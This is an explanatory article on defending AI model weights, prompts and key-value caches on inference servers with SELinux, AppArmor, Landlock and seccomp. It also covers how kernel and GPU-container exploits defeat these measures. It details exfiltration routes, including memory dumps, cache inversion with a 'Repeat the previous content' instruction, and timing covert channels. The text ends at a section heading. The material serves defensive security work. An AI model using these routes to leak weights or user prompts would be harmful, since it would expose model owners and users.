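# Operating-system isolation and reproducible builds for protecting AI model weights

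## What can an operating system read when a model is running?

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model without its owner's safeguards. Weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use. The research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to run a model for a thousand tokens (word fragments).

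Companies mostly run large models on servers in data centres. While a model is running, its weights and the users' prompts are in the server's memory in readable form. The operating system controls that memory, so whoever controls the operating system can usually copy what is there.

Mandatory access control and reproducible builds are two kinds of defence for model weights. Mandatory access control is a system-wide policy that limits what each program may do, even a program running as administrator. Reproducible builds let independent parties compile the same source code and get bit-for-bit the same program. They can then compare checksums (short fingerprints of files) to confirm that the software on a server was built from the code that reviewers read. How much either defence can achieve depends on what the operating system can read.

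### The kernel and the administrator

A process is a running program. It has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to reach files, devices, the network or more memory. The kernel also keeps processes out of each other's memory. It controls access to files through ordinary file permissions, known as discretionary access control. Each file's owner decides who may read or change it, and the kernel checks those permissions against the account running the process.

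These permissions do not bind the administrator, whose account on Linux is called root. Traditionally, according to the Linux manual's *capabilities(7)* page, a process running as root bypasses all of the kernel's permission checks. Linux has since split root's power into separate units, called capabilities, so that an operator can give a program some of them and withhold the rest. The list shows how much there was to split:

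- CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE ignores the read, write and execute permissions on files.
- CAP_SYS_PTRACE reads and writes the memory of other processes.
- CAP_SYS_RAWIO opens the special files that give access to the machine's physical memory.
- CAP_SYS_MODULE loads new code into the kernel itself.

An administrator normally has all of these. The last is the most serious, because kernel code can switch off or falsify any check the kernel makes. Splitting root's power has also worked less well than its designers hoped. So many operations depend on one capability, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, that the Linux manual warns developers it can plausibly be called "the new root".

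Discretionary access control can also fail against an attacker without root access, because a process gets all the rights of the account that started it. If an attacker takes over the program that serves the model, the kernel still allows its requests for the same files because they come from the same account.

### The weights: from disk to accelerator

The weights start as files on a disk, which a careful operator encrypts. In *Breaking the Ice*, Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang (2026) traced how vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, starts up. It builds the model's empty structure, then loads the weights from the files into the memory of the GPU, the chip that does most of the computing. In their main tests, the files were already in Linux's buffer cache, a part of main memory where the kernel keeps recently read file contents. With ordinary disk encryption, that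 cached copy is already decrypted.

According to *InstantInfer* (2026), systems conventionally load a model by copying one block of weights at a time from disk to main memory, then to GPU memory. The copy in main memory can remain after the transfer, and some serving systems deliberately keep one in a reserved pool so that the model starts faster next time. *Efficient Function-as-a-Service for Large Language Models with TIDAL* (2025) takes this practice as its starting point. On the TIDAL test machine, main memory was 10.7 times the size of GPU memory, which left room for such a copy.

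Once in GPU memory, the weights stay there unencrypted for as long as the service runs. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) notes that serving software also stores them in large contiguous blocks and a predictable order, so a raw dump of the memory is enough to rebuild the model. The paper presents software that scrambles this layout to protect against attackers who tap the hardware from outside. It states that the scrambling does not protect against someone who has taken over the host operating system, because they can read the map needed to unscramble the blocks.

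GPU memory is within the operating system's direct reach. NVIDIA's guide *Checkpointing CUDA Applications with CRIU* describes a tool that pauses a running program, waits for the GPU to finish its current work and copies the GPU's memory into main memory. A companion tool then writes the whole program to disk. NVIDIA built this so that operators could recover from faults and move jobs between machines. The guide's example needs two commands, run as an administrator. The initial version handled only one process at a time and could not handle memory shared between processes, so it would probably have failed on a large model spread over many GPUs. NVIDIA said that later drivers would lift those limits.

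### The prompt, the cache and the saved notes

A prompt reaches the data centre over an encrypted connection, and software there has to decrypt it before the model can use it. The software then unpacks the web request, inserts the prompt into a template and splits it into tokens. Any of these later steps can leave a copy of the text behind.

In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) put a random marker into each prompt, sent it to llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers, and searched the program's memory after the reply. Each request left 13 or 14 readable copies of its prompt. When twelve users took turns on the same running program, a single memory snapshot at the end contained prompts from eleven of them. The copies remain because when a piece of text outgrows its space in memory, the program copies it somewhere larger and releases the old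 space without wiping it. A patch that wiped some of the leftovers cut the recoverable text by 69 per cent, but prompts from eleven of the twelve users were still there. Data centres run different software, so the exact counts may not carry over, but most programs release memory without wiping it. An attacker who reads a server's memory once may therefore get earlier users' prompts as well as the current one.

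While the model works through a prompt, it also builds a key-value cache. For every token, it computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, at each of its layers, and stores them so that it need not recompute them for each new word of the reply. An attacker who steals the cache can turn these numbers back into text. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates three ways to do this. In the most general, the attacker recovers the text one token at a time by running a copy of the same model, computing the cache entry that each likely token would produce, and keeping the token whose entry matches the stolen one. In a cruder attack, the attacker adds an instruction such as "Repeat the previous content" to the stolen cache and lets the model answer. The third method reverses the arithmetic directly, but it works only on older model designs and mostly on the first layer.

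The guessing attack needs the weights, but this requirement offers little protection here because whoever controls the operating system can read them too. Luo and colleagues propose disguising the cache with secret matrices, with a slowdown that is mostly below one per cent. That should help when a service moves the cache to other machines or to storage. However, a hijacked kernel on the machine that holds the secret matrices could read them, unless the hardware hides them.

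Many services also keep saved memory, meaning notes about a user that carry over between conversations. When the user returns, the service fetches the notes from a database and adds them to the prompt, where they are as exposed as the rest of it. The database login also sits in the server's memory, so an attacker may get the notes of every user that login covers, including people who have not written to the model all day. Saved conversations can also leak without a break-in at the operating-system level. Ibrahim and colleagues found a flaw in llama.cpp that let one logged-in client restore another client's saved conversation, and it worked in all 200 of their trials.

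### Why disk and network encryption do not help

Disk encryption protects data from someone who steals the disk, and network encryption protects it from someone who intercepts network traffic. With either one, the server has to decrypt the data before using it, and the operating system can then read it.

Standard advice tends not to cover weights while a model is running. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, recommends that companies restrict access to deployed models' weights by role and encrypt them in storage and in transit, but it lists no control for weights in use. Luo and colleagues judge methods for computing on encrypted data far too slow for language models, and Jain and colleagues make a similar judgment about encrypting GPU memory, which the chip reads at full speed for every token. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues,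 2026), a draft standard for the most demanding level of protection, allows data to be unencrypted inside the accelerator during computation but calls for accelerators that can block access by their own host. The closest products now on sale are confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from the host operating system.

### Four ways to lose control of a server

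What an attacker can read, and which defence might help, depends on how the attacker got in.

Someone can hide harmful code in a program before it is installed on the server. In the XZ Utils case of 2024, code hidden in a small compression library would have given an outsider remote access to Linux machines.

**An attacker can hijack a running program** by exploiting a bug in legitimate software to make it run other commands. RAND lists prompts that trigger code execution as one way to steal weights. The attacker gains only the hijacked program's rights. This does not yet compromise the operating system, but it is a common first step towards doing so.

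An attacker who hijacks the kernel by exploiting a bug in it gets everything the kernel controls. People keep finding such bugs. Thiergart (2025) mentioned in *Security*, a talk that May, that someone had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown one in Linux.

**An administrator who misuses access** has a valid login and doesn't need to exploit a bug. Administrators can normally load code into the kernel, so they can do as much damage as an attacker who has hijacked it.

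| Case | Weights | Prompts and key-value cache | Saved memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious when installed | All, if the bad code is in the kernel or the inference program; otherwise whatever its account may read | Same as for weights | Same, plus whatever a stolen database login opens |
| Inference program hijacked | All that the program has loaded | Current users and probably recent ones | Notes already fetched, plus whatever the program's database login opens |
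| Kernel hijacked | All on the server | All on the server | All on the server, plus whatever any login stored there opens |
| Administrator misuses access | All on the server | All on the server | As with a hijacked kernel |

The inference program is the worst one for an attacker to hijack, because it needs access to the weights and prompts to run the model. An attacker who hijacks a program with much less access, such as one that collects performance statistics, must still find a way to reach them.

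Most discussion of these attackers uses the five classes in RAND's 2024 report, which sorts them by "operational capacity". OC1 is roughly one person with some skill, a few days and up to $1,000. OC2 is a capable individual with several weeks and $10,000. OC3 is ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, and also includes insiders, who have less money but start with access. OC4 is a hundred people with a year, $10 million and the backing of a state, and OC5 is a thousand people with years to spend and up to $1 billion. Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match these classes, so a system at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 attacker. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprinted both scales unchanged. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to reach with existing means. Thiergart's personal estimate in May 2025 was that most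 leading AI companies were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. If that was right, most of them were not yet secure against insiders, including their own administrators.

### How much there is to carry away

A thief who can read the weights still has to get them off the server, and they are very large. Their size is the number of parameters (the individual learned numbers) times the space each one takes. Kabakibo and colleagues give the example of a small model with 1.8 billion parameters at two bytes each, or 3.6 gigabytes. At the same precision, a model with 100 billion parameters takes 200 gigabytes, and one with a trillion takes two terabytes.

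A prompt of 2,560 tokens is tiny by comparison, at about 1,900 English words, or some 11 kilobytes of text. Its key-value cache is much bigger. *GPU-Resident Speculative Decoding for In-Browser LLM Inference with WebGPU* (2026) reports 63 to 671 megabytes for that many tokens in small models that run in a web browser, whose weights take up 0.3 to 4.3 gigabytes. But a thief who wants to know what a user wrote can take the text without the cache.

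Over a connection of one gigabit per second, two terabytes take about four and a half hours to send, while the 11-kilobyte prompt takes less than a thousandth of a second. RAND expects the size of the weights to make their theft easier to notice or prevent. Egress limits, which cap how much data can leave a protected network in a given time, rely on that size. A cap high enough to let the model's answers out will also let out a stolen prompt or one user's saved notes.

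## How does mandatory access control confine a program that has been taken over?

Ordinary file permissions do not restrict root, so an attacker who hijacks any program running as root can usually read the weights. Mandatory access control adds a second check, based on which program is requesting access. If the policy gives a web server no access to the weights, the kernel denies that access even when the server runs as root.

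### The reference monitor

The design goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and run their own programs on it. Anderson therefore assumed that the attacker was already a legitimate user and asked how to limit what that user's programs could reach.

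The proposed answer was a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of authorised uses. The list can take the form of a table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might use, and the permitted actions in the cells. Anderson set three requirements:

- Nobody can tamper with the mechanism, since an attacker who could change it could approve anything.
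- Every access goes through it. If some programs skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standard.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise they cannot know that it works in every case.

A Honeywell computer of the time, running the GCOS III operating system, met none of these requirements. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system to read or write data, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended. The operating system itself could not serve as the monitor, because with its supporting software it came to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify. Testers had already broken into it several times. Anderson thought similar criticisms applied to every other commercial system.

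Linux meets the second requirement reasonably well but does badly on the third. Its kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, and a bug in almost any part of it might let an attacker bypass the check.

### How Linux checks an operation

In March 2001 the US National Security Agency presented Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux), its version of mandatory access control, to Linux's kernel developers. Several other projects had rival designs. According to *Linux Security Modules*, by Smalley, Fraser and Vance, Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, responded by describing a common framework that any of them could plug into. The framework became part of the standard kernel in December 2003. It supplies hooks, which are points in the code where the kernel pauses and gets a decision from a security module, and it provides no protection without such a module.

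Wright, Cowan and colleagues (2002), in *Linux Security Modules*, set out the order of events when a program opens a file:

1. The program makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel.
2. The kernel finds its own internal record of the file.
3. It checks for errors, then checks the ordinary file permissions.
4. Just before opening the file, it calls the hook. The security module looks at the process and the file and answers yes or no.
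5. The kernel opens the file or returns an error.

The hook runs after the kernel has found the file, so the module checks the same object that the kernel is about to open. Checking requests as they entered the kernel would have been simpler, but at that point the kernel has only a file name, and an attacker might change what the name refers to after the check and before the kernel uses it.

The hooks mostly let a module add restrictions to ordinary permissions, because the kernel doesn't call the module if those permissions have already refused a request. Installing a module can therefore break programs, but it will rarely expose a file that ordinary permissions protect. Several modules can run together, and an operation goes ahead only if all of them allow it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Linux Security Module Usage* gives the order as capabilities first, then any "minor" modules with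 narrow purposes, then at most one "major" module such as SELinux or AppArmor.

### Type enforcement in SELinux

SELinux attaches a label of the form `user:role:type` to every process, file, socket and device. Most of its access rules are based on the type, which is called a domain when it belongs to a process. On Red Hat's version of Linux, for example, a web server runs in the domain `httpd_t`, and the pages it serves have the type `httpd_sys_content_t`.

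A policy consists mainly of allow rules, such as this one:

```
allow httpd_t httpd_sys_content_t : file { open read getattr };
```

The rule specifies the domain making the request, the type of the target, the kind of object and the permitted actions. It lets a process in `httpd_t` open and read files of type `httpd_sys_content_t` and view their attributes, such as size and date. If no rule permits an action, the kernel refuses it, even for root. *Concepts* (2006), a chapter of the textbook *SELinux by Example*, explains that SELinux has no default superuser.

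Red Hat's *Getting started with SELinux* gives the example of a web server and a database on the same machine. The web server runs under the type `httpd_t`, and no rule lets that type access files with the database's type. An attacker who hijacks the web server therefore cannot use it to open the database's files, nor can a hijacked database open the web server's files.

These rules would offer little protection if an attacker could start their own program in a privileged domain. A new program normally stays in the domain of the process that started it, and switching to a different domain requires three permissions. The textbook illustrates these permissions with the program that changes passwords. It runs in `passwd_t` and may edit the protected password file, which a user's command shell, running in `user_t`, may not edit.

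- The shell's domain needs *execute* permission on the password program's file, which has the type `passwd_exec_t`.
- The new domain, `passwd_t`, needs *entrypoint* permission on that file type. This determines which programs can start in the domain.
- The shell's domain needs *transition* permission to `passwd_t`.

The `type_transition` statement makes the domain switch automatic when the user runs the program, but grants no permission. A policy can also limit which domains each role may enter.

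The entrypoint permission stops an attacker from entering `passwd_t` by writing and running a new program. But an attacker who exploits a bug to hijack the password program while it is running is already in `passwd_t` and can do anything that domain's permissions allow. Type enforcement therefore works best when each domain has few permissions and the programs most exposed to attackers run in domains with no access to anything valuable.

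### Path rules, security levels and self-imposed limits

AppArmor, the default on Ubuntu and Debian, identifies files by path instead of by label. An administrator writes a profile for each program, listing the paths it may read or write, and even a non-expert can usually understand one. The main objection is that the same file can have more than one path. As LWN's *The AppArmor debate begins* explained, an attacker who can create a second name for a file, for instance with a link, may be able to reach it under a name that the profile does not forbid. An SELinux label stays with the file whatever its name. A strict AppArmor profile can stop a program from creating links, so this objection matters most when another, less restricted program can create the second name.

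SELinux also covers more of the kernel. In Linux 6.19, SELinux uses 217 hooks and AppArmor uses 80, according to the AppArmor project's own comparison, though the project warns against treating the count as a measure of security.

An older approach, multilevel security, ranks information by secrecy. In the model David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed in the 1970s, every process and object has a level made up of a rank *r* and a set of categories *C*. Level (r₁, C₁) *dominates* level (r₂, C₂) if r₁ ≥ r₂ and C₁ contains everything in C₂. A process may read an object only if the process's level dominates the object's ("no read up"), and may write to an object only if the object's level dominates the process's ("no write down"). SELinux offers a version of this model as an option, and *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, compares levels in the same way for the data an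 assistant handles.

Suppose an operator gives the weights the level (2, {weights}) and a user's network connection the level (0, {}). A program that reads the weights must have a level of at least (2, {weights}), so it cannot write to the user's connection. This prevents it from sending out the weights, but also from sending answers. The operator has to add a trusted program with permission to lower the level of answers before passing them on, and security depends on how well that program distinguishes answers from stolen weights. *Concepts* recommends type enforcement for most purposes, including many that involve classified data.

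An administrator sets SELinux and AppArmor policies, whereas a program can use Landlock to restrict itself without needing root. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) describes rules covering directories, network ports, capabilities and namespaces (the kernel's separate views of resources such as the network). A program can add rules but cannot remove those it has already applied, and any process it starts inherits them. A model server could open its weight files and then give up the right to open other files or make network connections. This helps if an attacker hijacks the program later, but not if the program was malicious from the start, because it would not restrict itself.

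Seccomp, another Linux feature, limits which system calls a process can make. Linux has more than 450 of them and most programs use only a few, so blocking the rest removes many opportunities to exploit kernel bugs. But a seccomp filter can check only the numbers passed with a call. A file name is stored elsewhere in memory, and the filter cannot read it, as AppArmor's *Where Do LSMs Fit* explains. The filter can therefore block all file opening but not the opening of one particular file. Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox" and presents it as a tool for people building one. Apple's operating systems have their own comparable sandboxing system.

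### A policy for an inference service

RAND's list of controls for model weights includes isolating the place where they are stored and separating the systems that process them. An operator can do something similar inside one server by splitting the inference service into three programs:

- A **front end** accepts users' connections, decrypts their prompts and passes them on through a local socket, a channel between programs on the same machine.
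- A **weight loader** reads the encrypted weight files and the key, writes the decrypted weights to a file held in memory, and exits.
- A **model runner** copies those weights to the GPU, receives prompts from the front end and returns answers.

The following sketch of the rules uses SELinux's syntax and leaves out the many routine permissions that real programs need, such as access to libraries and logs.

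```
# Front end: web connections, and a local socket to the runner
allow front_t self : tcp_socket { create bind listen accept read write };
allow front_t http_port_t : tcp_socket name_bind;
allow front_t self : unix_stream_socket { create connect read write };
allow front_t runner_sock_t : sock_file write;
allow front_t runner_t : unix_stream_socket connectto;

# Loader: encrypted weights and key in, decrypted weights out
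allow loader_t weights_disk_t : file { open read getattr };
allow loader_t weights_key_t : file { open read getattr };
allow loader_t weights_mem_t : file { create open write getattr };

# Runner: decrypted weights, GPU and local socket
allow runner_t weights_mem_t : file { open read map getattr };
allow runner_t gpu_device_t : chr_file { open read write ioctl map };
allow runner_t self : unix_stream_socket { create bind listen accept read write };
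neverallow runner_t * : { tcp_socket udp_socket rawip_socket packet_socket } *;
```

The last line, the `neverallow` rule, guards against mistakes. The runner already has no network access because no rule grants it. According to Chromium's *SELinux in ChromeOS*, `neverallow` makes the policy compiler check for conflicting allow rules but denies nothing while the system is running. If a colleague later adds a rule that gives the runner network access, the compiler will report the conflict.

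Suppose the front end runs as root and an attacker hijacks it through a bug in the code that handles web requests. The attacker has root's account but remains in the domain `front_t`.

| What the attacker tries | Permission needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open the encrypted weight files or the key | Read `weights_disk_t` or `weights_key_t` | Kernel refuses |
| Open the decrypted weights | Read `weights_mem_t` | Kernel refuses |
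| Read the runner's memory with a debugging tool | Trace processes in `runner_t` | Kernel refuses |
| Use the GPU directly | Open `gpu_device_t` | Kernel refuses |
| Read the raw disk instead of the files on it | Open the disk device | Kernel refuses |
| Start the loader again in its own domain | Transition to `loader_t` | Kernel refuses |
| Load new code into the kernel | Module-loading capability for `front_t` | Kernel refuses |
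| Switch SELinux's enforcement off | Change the enforcement mode | Kernel refuses |
| Read prompts and answers as they pass through | None, as the front end already holds them | Succeeds |
| Ask the model any number of questions | Connect to the runner, which the policy allows | Succeeds |
| Send the runner a request designed to exploit a bug | Connect to the runner, which the policy allows | Depends on the runner's code |

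Without SELinux, root's capabilities would normally let the attacker pass the checks in all eight refused cases. SELinux also checks the use of capabilities, so a root process in `front_t` can use only the capabilities that the policy grants to `front_t`. All of this assumes that the attacker cannot exploit the kernel.

If the service were a single program, the same bug in the web code would have exposed the weights immediately. Splitting the service keeps the code that handles untrusted network traffic from reaching the weights. It protects users much less, because an attacker who controls the front end can read their prompts for as long as the break-in lasts, along with any saved memory the front end can fetch.

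### Why the runner should have no network access

The runner has to read the weights, so no policy can withhold them from an attacker who hijacks it, but the policy can make them hard to send anywhere. If the runner could open network connections, the attacker could upload the weights to an outside server. If it has only a local socket, all data has to leave through the front end as answers.

The operator can limit that flow. If the front end passed on at most 100 kilobytes of answers a second, two terabytes of weights would take about 230 days to get out. The limit has to be enforced somewhere the attacker does not control. An attacker who has hijacked both programs would defeat a limit that the front end enforces on itself, so a separate machine between the server and the internet would be a better place for it.

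Very large models complicate this. If the weights are spread over several servers, the runners have to exchange data over a network. The operator then has to allow the runners some network access and can at best confine them to an internal network with no route to the outside.

### What a permitted channel lets through

Type enforcement checks each access separately. In the example, the runner may read the weights and write to the front end's socket, and the front end may write to the internet. Each permission is necessary, but together they form a path from the weights to the internet. If a hijacked runner sent pieces of the weights as answers, SELinux would not block or log anything. The attacker would not need to hijack the front end, because anyone with an ordinary user account could send a prompt containing an agreed phrase and collect the reply.

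*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) described the general problem of confining a program. A customer gives confidential data to a program that someone else wrote, and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson listed ways the program could leak the data and sorted them into three kinds.

Storage channels are places that the program can write to and an outsider can read, such as a file. Some are hard to recognise. Lampson gave the example of a system that refuses to open a file for writing while another program is reading it. A program with permission only to read the file can signal a one by keeping it open and a zero by closing it. A second program receives the signal by repeatedly trying to open the file for writing and recording whether each attempt fails.

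Legitimate channels carry information that the program is supposed to send. Lampson's example was the bill for the service, whose amount could encode a few bits of the customer's data. A language model's answer is also a legitimate channel, and it can carry far more data.

A covert channel carries information through something that was not meant for communication, as when one program slows the computer down and speeds it up in a pattern that another program detects. In an inference service, a hijacked runner could vary the delay between the words of an answer. If it produced 50 tokens a second and hid one bit in the delay before each, two terabytes of weights would take about 10,000 years to send. An 11-kilobyte prompt would take about half an hour, and a 256-bit encryption key about five seconds. An attacker who had already copied the encrypted weight files would need only the key, which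 is a reason to give it to the loader alone.

Lampson considered isolating the program completely, which would prevent leaks but is impractical because a useful program has to call other software. A less drastic rule was that any program it calls must also be confined unless it is trusted. To block legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed that the customer should decide everything that goes into them. This can work for a bill, because the customer can calculate the price from published rates, but it cannot work for a language model's answer, because the customer does not know the answer in advance.

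The remaining option was to accept some leakage and limit its rate, which Lampson thought would take fewer resources. Steven Lipner reached a similar view in 1975. According to a Purdue University lecture summary, he found that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of speed, but that closing covert channels would bring an "unreasonable performance penalty". A rate limit protects the weights much better than it protects prompts or keys.

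### A test on a small image model

*Securing AI model deployments with SELinux* (2025), an article in ADMIN, a magazine for system administrators, describes a test in which ResNet-18, an image classifier, ran behind a simple web interface on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9. The experimenters attacked it with SELinux in permissive mode, which logs policy violations but blocks nothing, and again in enforcing mode. They tried to change the model's files without authorisation, run unauthorised workloads, steal files and tamper with directories. The article reports that SELinux could block unauthorised access, modification and misuse of computing resources.

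This is weak evidence about the security of a large AI service. Permissive mode enforces only ordinary permissions, so any attack that those permissions allow and the SELinux policy forbids should succeed in permissive mode and fail when the policy is enforced. The test mainly confirms that SELinux works as documented and that the policy covered the chosen attacks. An attacker would look for one it did not cover. None of the four attack types involves reading weights from a running program's memory or exploiting the kernel. ResNet-18 also has only about 12 million parameters and can run on one server, whereas a large language model may need a network of machines.

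Confinement also depends on the choice of labels. According to the article, one of the labels the experimenters used was `public_content_t`. Red Hat's standard policy lets several network services, including web and file-transfer servers, read files with that label. It suits public downloads, but an operator who applied it to secret weights would let those services read them.

### Writing the policy and keeping it on

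Mandatory access control adds little computing overhead. AppArmor's comparison puts the overhead of both systems at typically under 5 per cent in tests of individual operations, and often too small to measure in whole workloads. Writing and maintaining the policies is the larger burden. *Concepts* describes the challenge as finding the "many thousands of accesses" that a system needs in order to work, while granting nothing unnecessary. An attacker who takes over a service can use any unnecessary access its policy allows. An inference service is likely to need frequent policy revisions, because updates to its GPU drivers and serving software can change which files and devices it uses.

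*Characterizing SEAndroid Policies in the Wild* (2015), a study of the policies on Android phones, called SELinux the most fine-grained of Linux's mandatory access control systems and noted that it was widely considered the most difficult to understand. Misconfigured access policies in general, not just in SELinux, accounted for nearly 8 per cent of data breaches in 2022, according to an incident database cited in *Automated SELinux RBAC Policy Verification Using SMT* (2023). That paper proposes checking SELinux policies automatically with a logic solver, and *Machine Learning-Based Security Policy Analysis* (2025) tries machine learning for a similar purpose. Such tools can find rules that break a stated requirement, but someone still has to decide what the requirements are.

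When a policy breaks a program, the quickest fix is to stop enforcing the policy. In SELinux, an administrator can do this for the whole machine with `setenforce 0`, or for a single domain by making it permissive. Red Hat provides both options for finding faults and advises against running production systems in permissive mode. It is unclear how often administrators do so anyway. TechTarget's *Compare two Linux security modules SELinux vs AppArmor* claims that administrators rarely disable AppArmor because it is easier to use, which implies that they disable SELinux more often, but it gives no figures.

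Even when SELinux is enforcing, it may not confine the people and programs the operator expects it to. According to AppArmor's comparison, Docker, a popular tool for running programs in isolated containers, does not use SELinux on Red Hat systems unless the operator turns that option on. Red Hat Enterprise Linux also places all human users, including administrators, in an unconfined category by default. Users in that category can read nearly every file on the machine, so a dishonest administrator could copy the weights without disabling SELinux. To prevent this, the operator has to assign administrators to restricted SELinux users and remove their ability to change the policy, including through the machine's boot settings.

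## Why does mandatory access control fail when the kernel is compromised?

SELinux stops a hijacked front end from opening the weights because the kernel checks the request against SELinux's policy and enforces the result. An attacker who can run code inside the kernel can bypass that check. Almost all of the Linux kernel runs with the same privileges, so a bug in network protocol code or a graphics driver can give an attacker the same power over memory that SELinux's own code has.

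### What an attacker can do inside the kernel

Once attackers can read and write kernel memory, they have several ways round the policy:

- **Change a label.** The kernel keeps each process's account and SELinux label in a record in its own memory. If an attacker rewrites the label `front_t` as `loader_t`, SELinux will apply the loader's rules to the front end.
- **Change the settings.** The loaded policy and the switch between permissive and enforcing mode are also data in kernel memory.
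- **Avoid the check.** The hooks run when a program makes a request. Kernel code can read the memory that holds the decrypted weights without making one.

A stricter policy does not help once the kernel is compromised. Anderson required that the reference monitor be tamperproof, and SELinux meets that requirement only as long as nobody can exploit the kernel it runs in.

The policy can still make the kernel harder to compromise. An attacker usually starts from a hijacked program, which has to reach the faulty kernel code. If the policy denies that program access to the feature containing the bug, the attacker has to find another bug.

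### How many kernel flaws are there?

Linux kernel developers publish thousands of flaws a year. In 2024, they assigned 4,325 CVE numbers (identifiers in the public catalogue of software flaws), according to noze's *432 Linux kernel CVEs in two days* (2026). TechSpot (2026) reports an average of about 500 CVEs per release from version 6.9 to 6.19, around 1,000 from version 7.0, and more than 1,500 in version 7.2. AI tools found most of the recent ones. Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* attributes the rise to better searching rather than worse code.

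These totals exaggerate the danger. The kernel team assigns CVE numbers liberally because it considers almost any kernel bug potentially exploitable. Of the 305 flaws in a Debian update of May 2026, Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026051411* (2026) rated 86 per cent low and 1 per cent high. Many flaws are also in code that a given machine never uses. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, estimated in *432 Linux kernel CVEs* (2026) that an operator who compares the affected files with those in use has to consider only about 10 per cent of the flaws.

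But an attacker needs only one good flaw. *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011* (Whittaker, 2026) describes GhostLock, a flaw that had been in the kernel for 15 years and let an ordinary user become root in about five seconds, with a 97 per cent success rate.

Most of these attacks require the attacker to already be running code on the machine. Kroah-Hartman made this point in *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*, calling recent flaws "very minor" because few systems have untrusted users. A dedicated inference server may have no untrusted users, but an attacker who hijacks its front end becomes one, and a cloud company that rents out GPUs runs its customers' code all the time.

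### When SELinux stopped an exploit

On some systems, SELinux stopped the public exploit for CIFSwitch, a flaw disclosed in May 2026. When Linux connects to certain shared network folders, the kernel has a helper program fetch a login ticket. An ordinary user could forge the kernel's request and trick the helper into running the user's code as root. The exploit never corrupted kernel memory, so SELinux could still check its steps. According to AlmaLinux (2026), the default policy in version 10 of its free, Red Hat-compatible operating system denied some of those steps.

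The default policy in version 9.7 did not block the exploit. Asim Manizada, who discovered the flaw, listed that version in *CIFSwitch* (2026) with several other systems that were exploitable as shipped. AlmaLinux also warned that a variant that took a different route might bypass the policy in version 10, and told users to install the corrected kernel anyway.

Copy Fail, disclosed a month earlier, let an ordinary user alter the kernel's cached copy of nearly any file the user could read. Red Hat's *A practical look at what happens when kernel bugs meet containers* describes a test in which the tester used it to become root inside a container within seconds, but could not get from there to the host. SELinux was one obstacle, but the container's root account also had no real capabilities outside the container, so the test does not show whether SELinux alone would have stopped the attack. The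 tester added that a container deployed with an administrator's settings might have given a different result.

SELinux did not stop attacks through CVE-2026-53362, a flaw in the kernel's IPv6 networking code. The kernel failed to check a length and wrote past the end of a buffer. According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026), attackers could use this to read and write any kernel memory, then overwrite their own credentials, bypass SELinux and escape the container. SecurityWeek linked the flaw's inclusion on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities to an incident at OpenAI.

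SELinux's own code can also be flawed. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-46054* describes missing checks on the layered file system that containers commonly use. A local attacker could access files there by mapping them into memory, even if the policy prohibited it.

### Accelerator drivers and shared device files

An AI server needs a large amount of extra kernel code for its accelerators. AMD's GPU driver has millions of lines, although many of them are machine-generated lists of hardware registers. The driver accepts complicated commands from ordinary programs, manages the GPU's memory and runs with full kernel privileges.

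Programs reach the driver through device files. The example policy for an inference service lets the model runner open files labeled `gpu_device_t` and send commands to the device with `ioctl`, a general-purpose system call. SELinux can restrict which command numbers a program sends, but it does not examine the data sent with each command. If the driver mishandles that data, a hijacked runner may be able to take over the kernel through a channel that the policy has to leave open. The front end has no access to the GPU, so an attacker there would need a different bug.

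The Debian update fixed one such bug in the part of AMD's driver that accepts commands, though the bug only let a local user crash the system. An Ubuntu update listed by Mondoo fixed flaws in GPU drivers, the kernel's compute accelerator framework and its direct memory access code.

Many AI companies run their software in containers, which have their own view of files and the network but share the host's kernel. To use a GPU, a container needs the host's device files and matching driver libraries. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit runs as root outside the container to add them, and researchers have found serious flaws in that step.

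CVE-2024-0132 let an attacker access the host's files through a malicious container image. NVIDIA's toolkit checked a file location before using it, but the image could change what the location referred to between the two steps. NVIDIA released a fix in version 1.16.2 in September 2024. That fix was incomplete, so a second followed in version 1.17.4.

CVE-2025-23266 was a flaw in how the NVIDIA Container Toolkit handled hooks, small programs that run while a container is being set up. One privileged hook accepted settings from the container's image, so a malicious image could make it run the attacker's code. *NVIDIAScape*, by Wiz, the security company that found the flaw, states that this gave full root access to the host. SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw* noted the risk to proprietary models on machines that several customers share. According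 to Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902* (2025), the flaw affected versions up to 1.17.7 and was fixed in 1.17.8.

Neither flaw was in the kernel. SELinux could in principle have limited the damage, but the toolkit has to pass host files and devices into containers, so any workable policy gives it broad rights. Operators therefore have to trust the toolkit almost as much as the kernel.

### Devices that read memory directly

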